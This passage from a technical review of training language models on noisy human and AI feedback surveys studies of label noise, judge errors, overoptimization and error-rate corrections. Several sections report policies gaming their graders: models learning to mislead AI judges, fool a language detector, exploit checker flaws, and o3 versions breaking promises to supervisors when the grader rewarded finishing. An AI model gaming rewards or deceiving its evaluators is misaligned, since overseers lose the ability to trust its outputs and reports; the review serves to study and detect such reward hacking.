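| 30% | 10,000 | – | 39% |
| 30% | 20,000 | 22% | 80% |

By the formula, raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% requires four times as many labels, but these agents had at most twice as many. The shortage may explain part of the drop, which is much steeper than the one Gao and colleagues found below 30% noise. The difference is probably because their policy could already write reasonable summaries, while the robot had to learn the task from the labels.

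Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare a simulated one-legged robot's attempts at a backflip. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written. If those disagreements were random errors, the 100 labels would have been worth only four clean ones. Yet the robot learned to do consecutive backflips when trained on them with RIME.

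More likely, many of the disagreements weren't random errors, or weren't errors at all. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that people and scripted teachers often disagree. In a maze, for instance, human teachers noticed whether the agent was heading in the right direction, but the script did not account for this. A labeller's accuracy against a script is therefore not the same as its accuracy against people.

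### Learning from labels that are 70% accurate

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced the scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini. The model reads the coordinates of the robot's hand, the object and the target at each moment, and picks the better of two short stretches of the robot's behavior.

Used on its own for the button task, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the script only 58.2% of the time, and the agent learned little. Early in training both stretches usually fail, and it is hard to judge which failure is better. Tu and colleagues made two changes:

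1. **A double-check.** The model judges each pair again with the order reversed, and the program discards the pair if the two verdicts conflict.
2. **Imagined attempts.** The model writes a better version of the stretch it preferred, as a list of coordinates. The program adds this as a new pair, with the imagined version labelled the winner. The version doesn't have to be physically possible, because the reward model only scores the situations in it.

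| Task | Accuracy without the double-check | Accuracy with it | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 63% | 72% | 37% |
| Open a door | 60% | 65% | 38% |
| Unlock a door | 66% | 72% | 34% |
| Pull a handle | 61% | 68% | 37% |

Both accuracy columns show results from training that included the imagined attempts. Across eight tasks, the full method did about as well overall as PEBBLE with the scripted teacher, though it learned more slowly on some.

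This doesn't show that 70% accuracy is enough, because the figures cover only pairs of real attempts. The imagined attempts supplied extra labels that were probably more reliable. They earned a higher average reward from the script than the real attempts GPT-4o-mini had preferred. Success rates were much lower without the imagined attempts.

The double-check also helps less than it appears to. Checking 100 button-task pairs takes 200 queries and leaves 63 labels at 72% accuracy, which are about as informative as 13 clean labels. Using the same 200 queries to collect unchecked labels at 63% accuracy would give the equivalent of about 14. If new pairs are plentiful and the errors are random, labelling more of them once works about as well. The double-check makes more sense when pairs are scarce or when including the inconsistent pairs as ties harms the reward model, as it did in Tu and colleagues'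 experiments.

GPT-4o labeled the drawer task more accurately than GPT-4o-mini but cost about 20 times as much. By the same arithmetic, even a perfect label is worth only five times as much as one with 72% accuracy, so GPT-4o is worth its price only if GPT-4o-mini's errors are systematic, or if another cost, such as running the robot, matters more than the price of labels.

### When errors depend on what the labeller sees

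Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random flips with errors that concentrate on particular kinds of pair. They trained simulated robots with RIME, which was designed for random flips. These are the average final returns of two of the robots (higher is better):

| Which pairs get wrong labels | Cheetah, 10% wrong | Cheetah, 30% | Cheetah, 40% | Walker, 10% wrong | Walker, 30% | Walker, 40% |
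|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 473 | 309 | 848 | 363 | 120 |
| Similar attempts | 585 | 381 | 270 | 777 | 517 | 360 |
| Attempts the reward model scores alike | 550 | 182 | 2 | 918 | 498 | 113 |
| A mixture of the last two | 562 | 295 | 0 | 762 | 369 | 170 |

The returns are averages of five runs that often differed by 100 points or more, so small differences between them mean little. But at the same 40% error rate, the cheetah robot either ran moderately well or didn't run at all. On the walker, concentrated errors were often less harmful than random ones.

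RIME detects wrong labels by checking whether they conflict with the reward model. If the reward model gives two attempts nearly equal scores, neither label conflicts with it much, so RIME misses the wrong one. At least one of three algorithms with no special defence against noise beat RIME in 94% of the cheetah comparisons, 63% of the walker comparisons and 56% of those with a four-legged robot.

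These results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the kind of noise hardly mattered, but the two studies used different noise. Gao and colleagues' stochastic noise never flips a pair more than half the time, so most labels on any pair would still be right. Li and colleagues' third kind of noise always flips the pairs it affects, so more labels on those pairs would make things worse.

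Li and colleagues also used real judges, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole. For comparison, they flipped correct labels at random at each judge's error rate. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Judge | Wrong labels | Return with the judge's labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
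| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest judge was wrong almost half the time, yet its labels trained a far better agent than randomly flipped labels did. As in RL-VLM-F, most of the errors were on pairs of similar pictures, where they do little harm. If the judge guessed on 91.6% of pairs and was always right on the rest, its error rate would be 45.8%, and 100 of its labels would contain 8.4 clean ones. If the same error rate were spread evenly across all pairs, 100 labels would be worth only 0.7 clean ones.

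The pattern reversed with the 32-billion-parameter judge, whose labels trained a worse agent than labels with the same error rate but random errors. Li and colleagues ran the larger judges only once, so the difference may be due to chance. On a harder task, in which a robot arm had to move a football into a goal, the judges were wrong 30% to 46% of the time and no agent succeeded.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

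Developers usually rate a reward model by the share of preference pairs it orders correctly. That share doesn't measure how far apart the model's scores are, and it depends on which pairs are in the test.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is very slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them accurately. A less accurate reward model whose scores vary more can train a better policy in the same time. Their experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported this.

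Training with the standard penalty for moving away from the starting policy multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(score gap ÷ β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy writes a good answer and a bad one equally often, and β is 0.1. A reward model that scores the good answer 0.02 higher raises that answer's share to 55%, while one that scores it 0.5 higher raises the share to 99%, even though both models rank the pair correctly. If the scores are just too close together, developers can multiply them or lower β, but this also magnifies any errors in the scores.

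Rescaling doesn't help if the reward model can't distinguish between the policy's own answers. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a test contain an obviously bad answer and 20% contain two typical answers from the policy. A reward model that gets all the obvious pairs right and guesses on the rest scores 90%, but it gives the policy almost no useful training signal. One that is right 75% of the time on both kinds scores lower but would train the policy better. For the same reason, Razin and colleagues show, a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

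*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy on a difficult benchmark with their performance in use. Accuracy was a good predictor of how well a reward model picked the best of several finished answers, but a weaker predictor of results from reinforcement learning with PPO. Reward models with low scores trained poor policies, but a high score didn't guarantee a good policy, especially when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

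In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a less accurate judge trained better policies. The judge scored answers against a checklist for each instruction, much as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Specialised reward models were more accurate on a standard preference benchmark, but when both kinds of judge supplied preferences for training Qwen2.5 7B, only the checklist improved the policy on all five tests, including a 6-point gain on one instruction-following test. The benchmark tests general preferences, while the checklist scores the particular requirements of each training prompt. A developer choosing between judges would therefore learn more from a small set of trusted comparisons between the policy's own answers to its training prompts than from such a benchmark.

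## When does a feedback model that is rarely wrong still spoil the policy?

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 has a flaw that makes a judge score it above any good answer. A test set of 500 answers will probably contain no such answer, so the judge will look excellent. But a developer who samples 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a flawed answer 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers in much the same way, and it also makes the policy more likely to produce the ones it finds.

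A policy can find a judge's flaws especially easily on hard questions. Suppose the judge's only mistake is to accept wrong answers that have a certain feature, and 2% of the policy's answers have it. When the policy samples eight answers to a question it can't solve, there is a 15% chance that at least one has the feature. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.6 and each of the others −0.4, so the policy can learn only the feature from that question. The feature also earns a reward on other questions, while a correct answer earns one only on its own question. Once every answer has the feature, the judge accepts everything, and its J (true positive rate minus false positive rate) falls from 0.98 to zero.

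If a feedback model accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, there is no pattern in its errors for the policy to exploit, so random errors mostly slow training down.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time and see its effect. They trained two open models, Qwen3 1.7B and OLMo3 7B, which both initially got roughly 20% of their answers right.

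They distinguish four outcomes. Training is *ideal* if it goes as it would with a perfect checker, and *delayed* if the policy reaches a similar accuracy later. It *plateaus* if accuracy rises but stops at a lower level, and *collapses* if accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero.

| Checker's error | Outcome | Qwen3 1.7B, answers right | OLMo3 7B, answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ideal | 85.6% | 93.5% |
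| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | Delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a certain opening word | Plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word linked to computer code | Collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every answer by about step 50 of 500. Almost all of them then got the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from.

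The two words did different damage because the policy learned the way of answering that went with each word, instead of just adding the word to its usual answers. It still worked through the sum when it used the opening word, but with the code word it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the output.

Rejecting correct answers did much less harm, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever caused the rejection. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving, while OLMo3 learned to fool the language detector.

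### Why the error rate doesn't predict the damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by defining the *conditional advantage* of a feature, which is the average advantage that answers with the feature would get from a perfect checker.

Suppose 20% of the policy's answers to a question are right. With a perfect checker, each right answer would get an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. If answers with a certain feature are right 30% of the time, their average advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25. If they are right only 10% of the time, it is −0.25, and rewarding the feature trains the policy toward a habit that is more common in wrong answers.

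They tested the idea in 51 training runs, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Answers with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

If a phrase that appears with wrong answers is common at first, it comes to dominate the policy's answers and ruins the policy. A rarer one tends to disappear, because the policy becomes more accurate by writing answers without it. Phrases that appear with right answers spread along with those answers, even if they are rare at first. The feedback model then accepts nearly everything, and accuracy stops rising.

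At the start of the run in the first row, the checker accepted all the right answers and about 14% of the wrong ones, so J was roughly 0.86. If those errors had been random, they would have slowed training only slightly.

A checker with a lower error rate can even do more harm. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But the policy trained with it ended up less accurate, probably because the one-sided errors taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

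The outcome also depends on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote the code word, so a checker that wrongly accepted it did no harm. But when the checker accepted near misses, the model collapsed at nearly every tolerance tried. The main results held for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. Results also depended on how reliably exploiting the flaw earned reward. When the checker accepted the code word only half the time, training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

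These errors were planted in one simple task, and a policy may never encounter a real judge's flaws. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 10 training runs used the same yes-or-no judge and differed only in their random seed, and 5 of them collapsed.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Overoptimization had often been observed in RLHF but not carefully measured until Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized a policy against each small model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

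They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average increase in the log-probability of the new policy's answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000.

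Larger reward models and more preference data led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, so it only had the same effect as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

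Simple noise can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its expected true quality is 1 point above average. The score overstates how good the answer is, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the missing term. Its model of an AI judge is

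judge's score = true quality + bias + noise,

where bias covers things like a preference for long or flattering answers. The policy can keep raising the bias term after it has stopped improving. A separate reward model isn't necessary for this to happen. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have found the same rise and fall when a policy learns directly from preferences.

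### Labels that go stale

A judge can also catch fewer mistakes without the policy learning any trick, because better models make subtler mistakes. The earlier drop in the share of wrong answers rejected, from 68% to 17%, comes from *Variation in Verification* by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025). They had 15 models judge one another's answers without seeing the reference answers. In that example, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, on factual questions and verbal reasoning as well as maths.

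Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes. Stronger models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a good solution.

This makes filtering much less useful. Even if Qwen2.5 72B accepted every right answer, filtering would multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by at most 3.1 for Llama's answers and 1.2 for Qwen3's. On answers from strong models, filtering with GPT-4o, a stronger judge, helped little more than filtering with Qwen2.5 7B.

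These answers came from different models, not from one policy at different stages of training, so they don't show how quickly a judge's labels become outdated. A better policy also makes fewer mistakes.

### Training against AI judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracks a judge's mistakes during training. The policy, Qwen2.5 7B, answered medical and scientific questions, and the judge marked each answer against a checklist. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers but had no influence on training.

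Every 25 steps, they looked at the checklist items the policy had just begun to get credit for and counted how many of those credits all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
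| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit in only about 10% of its verdicts before training, but by the end, most of the new credit the policy received was undeserved. Part of the increase may have come from real improvement running out, so that mistakes made up more of the remaining changes. But the policy's HealthBench score also fell. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it was still improving when training ended.

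Both judges wrongly gave credit for items that an answer met only in part, left unstated or addressed too loosely, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the checklist, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the checklist. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the checklist without being shown it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the judge's own scores kept rising.

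### Judges that reason before they score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges work better in training if they reason before giving a score. As in the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they used a larger model as the standard, in this case gpt-oss-120b. They trained Qwen3 judges of various sizes to reproduce its scores, then used these judges to train policies.

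Policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got nearly perfect scores from their own judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. With larger judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. Policies trained with reasoning judges seemed to do much better. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, with a sharp increase after 700 to 1,000 steps.

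When the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b too. Its outputs got high marks without doing what the user asked. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this didn't stop it. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%.

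A high score from a stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that a policy has improved, and the same caution applies to the panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training also didn't predict how gpt-oss-120b would score the policies trained with that judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, but its policies got poor scores. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a slightly lower alpha, 0.86, and its policies got high scores.

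### Does the judge or the gap set the pace?

There are two proposed explanations for how fast a policy learns to exploit a judge: it depends on the judge's capability relative to the policy's, or it depends on the judge alone. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school maths problems, using 12 pairings of policy and judge, without showing the judges reference answers.

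The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which initially solved 33% of new problems. The second column gives the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy before training | Answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Answers right after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% |
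| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| None (true labels) | – | – | 32% |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. The judges caused the large drops, but they weren't the only reason for the lack of progress, since true labels didn't clearly improve this small policy either. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points from true labels but didn't clearly improve with any judge.

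Better judges were fooled less deeply, and weaker evidence suggests they were also fooled more slowly. The gap in ability between the 0.5B policy and its 3B Qwen2.5 judge was larger than the gap between the 1.5B policy and its 7B judge. If the gap determined the speed, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool, but it lost half of its ability to reject wrong answers 3.5 times sooner.

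Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies larger than their judges.

### Right verdicts on the wrong standard

A judge can apply its instructions perfectly and still train a worse policy if the instructions leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the policy trained on gpt-oss-120b's medical verdicts. When the panel used the checklists, it preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the checklists, it preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%.

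On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). The checklists help explain why. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% checked for mistakes or unwanted content.

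A more accurate judge roughly halved the loss in overall quality on medical questions but couldn't eliminate it, because the checklists still lacked some criteria. The panel's judgments without checklists may have their own biases, such as favoring short answers too strongly. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the checklists would solve the problem.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes checklists harder to exploit by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each training step. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. But the method can't penalize a fault that no item covers.

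### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote of nine would be much more accurate than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the standard. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

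effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. This is the same formula that limits the value of extra preference labels with shared errors. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.6.

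The panel of judges was 72.0% accurate, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

These correlations come from answers that no policy had optimized. Training can steer the policy towards the mistakes that all the judges share. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) trained a Qwen3 policy on its own verdicts about school maths answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families, which had played no part in training, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma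 judge all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers still got through, and using such a panel as the training reward didn't solve the problem.

Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the policy reasoned normally and got 84% right, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true accuracy by only about 9 points, because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

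Making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's worked far better than adding judges. It cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to about 1%. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. But the judge has to be able to solve the problem, so the method loses the main advantage of AI feedback, which is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, so it wouldn't work for an essay.

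### Learning to please the grader

Even perfect labels can leave it unclear what a policy has learned. If a grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two models apart.

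The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. The more the copies' behaviour follows what the grader supposedly rewards, the more *reward-seeking* the model is.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

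| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless style choices, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. The models' preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

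Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat. Changing what the grader supposedly favoured shifted this model's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. All these tests involved coding, and models may behave differently in ordinary conversation.

Reward-seeking is hard to train away. Training on more varied situations doesn't help if the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each one, because it still gets full reward. This applies to any grader, so replacing an AI grader with oracle labels wouldn't necessarily help.

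Reward-seeking could also make a judge's flaws more dangerous. The policies that Egashira and colleagues trained had to find a flaw by chance before they could learn to exploit it, so a rare flaw often did no harm. A model that reasons about its grader might instead work out where the flaw is.

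## How many trusted labels are still needed?

A developer who trains on an AI judge's verdicts still needs some labels from people or an oracle. A few hundred are enough to usefully measure the judge's error rates. Repairing a training run going wrong has taken far more, between a tenth and half of the labels full supervision would use.

Extra computation doesn't seem to remove the need for trusted labels. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths with artificial errors in the rewards, and increased computation by having the models write more answers to each question. The errors still reduced accuracy after a large increase in computation, although Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors only slow learning.

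### Measuring the judge

Suppose a developer takes one answer from the current policy to each of 200 questions, and a trusted checker finds 80 right and 120 wrong. The judge accepted 72 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Its TPR is 0.90, its FPR is 0.20, and J, the difference between them, is 0.70. The standard error of J is

√[0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 80 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 120] = 0.05,

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. If only 20 of the 200 answers had been right, the same rates would give an interval from 0.56 to 0.84, because 20 answers say little about the TPR.

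Trusted labels are more informative when the answers belong to different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 200 answers to 25 questions provide only as much information as about 42 independent answers, and the interval widens to roughly 0.49 to 0.91.

The answers should also come from the policy itself, because its real mistakes may be harder to spot than artificial ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) instead measured reward models on about 1,500 school maths answers, after making half of them wrong by changing numbers.

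Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting J, with an interval, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. Stopping a bad run requires checks in between. In the earlier example of ten runs with the same judge, most of the five that collapsed had settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. The later checks can be small, since 30 wrong answers from each of two checkpoints are usually enough to detect a rise in the FPR from 0.2 to 0.6.

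A small sample can't rule out a rare flaw. Zhu and Kang found no errors in 100 verdicts from their GPT-5 judge, but this showed only that the error rate was below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Repeated checks help because a flaw soon shows up more often once the policy learns to exploit it.

### Which verdicts to check

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that when a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, its rejections were nearly always right, but it rejected only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. With a judge like this, trusted labels are best used to check the answers it accepts. Other checks caught a larger share of errors, with public code tests catching 82% to 91% of wrong programs and constraint checks catching 35% to 56% of wrong answers to logic puzzles.

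Rule-based maths checkers tend instead to reject correct answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, so rechecking rejections is more useful for these checkers. A developer who checks one kind of verdict more heavily has to weight the results by how often the judge gives each kind. Without this weighting, checking a larger share of accepted answers than of rejected ones makes both the TPR and the FPR look higher than they are.

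### Correcting for known error rates

Once the error rates are known, the training algorithm can allow for them, much as the robust DPO loss does for preferences. Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two ways to do this. Let r be 1 if the judge accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The *backward correction* replaces r with

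(r − FPR) ÷ J.

AceMath-7B-RM has an FPR of 0.02 and a J of 0.588, so the corrected reward is 1.67 for an accepted answer and −0.03 for a rejected one. On average, right answers then get 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge. When J is small, the corrected rewards are very noisy. El Mansouri and colleagues used a reward model for code that had a J of only 0.24, so a right answer would get 1.98 if accepted and −2.24 if rejected.

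The *forward correction* needs only the TPR. It can weight each answer by

r − TPR.

Right answers then average zero and wrong ones average −J. Training makes the wrong answers less likely, which makes the right ones more likely. Cai and colleagues estimate the TPR during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the rechecked share at about 10% of rejections. This saves human labels, but any mistakes by the small model carry over into the estimate.

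GRPO would cancel the backward correction when it standardizes the rewards within each group. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore mostly used Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They estimated each judge's error rates from a fifth of the data and got these results:

| Policy | Judge | Task | Accuracy without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AceMath-7B-RM | School maths | 52.5% | 59.2% |
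| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School maths | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | School maths | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School maths | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 8.6% | 8.7% |

These gains may not come from correcting errors. With a single pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM, so training still favours the same answers in each group. The correction strengthens the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but weakening the penalty would do the same. Egashira and colleagues likewise describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

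Two other results support the same conclusion. With mild artificial noise, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction has a regularizing effect, but the updates with perfect rewards may have been too weak. They also corrected the reward in ordinary GRPO while still dividing by the reward's standard deviation. By their own argument, this correction should change nothing, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one judge and rose by 0.8 with the other, so differences of a few points may be chance.

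Gupta and Joshi report a larger gain from the forward correction when a checker rejected right answers because of their format. The result was 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gain over an ordinary rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Neither correction is likely to work when the wrong labels resemble the policy's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on maths problems, half of which had wrong answer keys of this kind, and supplied the true noise rates. It gave no consistent improvement over plain GRPO. On database queries with real annotation errors, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on clean data, and gpt-oss-120b did significantly worse with the correction than without it. If a question's answer key contains the policy's most common mistake, J is negative for that question,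 and a correction based on the average error rate keeps pushing the policy towards the mistake until someone fixes the key.

### Mixing in an oracle

Trusted labels can also be used directly in training. Egashira and colleagues did this in their arithmetic experiments by alternating a flawed checker with a perfect one over 500 steps of 256 answers each. Where the flawed checker alone made learning plateau, using the perfect one on every tenth step, for 12,800 of the 128,000 verdicts, was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. When the flaw was accepting any answer with the code word, the same share only slowed the collapse. Preventing it took the perfect checker on every second step, or 64,000 verdicts.

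Even then, the policy usually kept exploiting the flaw by combining the rewarded habit with correct arithmetic, which satisfied both checkers. The flawed checker ended up accepting everything, so the policy learned only from the perfect checker's steps, and the developer might as well have dropped the flawed one. The habit also stays in the policy's answers. This is harmless when the habit is an unnecessary opening word, but it would be harmful if the policy had learned to flatter the user.

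Checking one answer per question may be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe JURY-RL, which takes the policy's most common answer and uses the proof checker Lean to decide whether to trust it. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. The method relies on Lean, and few subjects outside mathematics have a comparable tool.

### Choosing which problems to label

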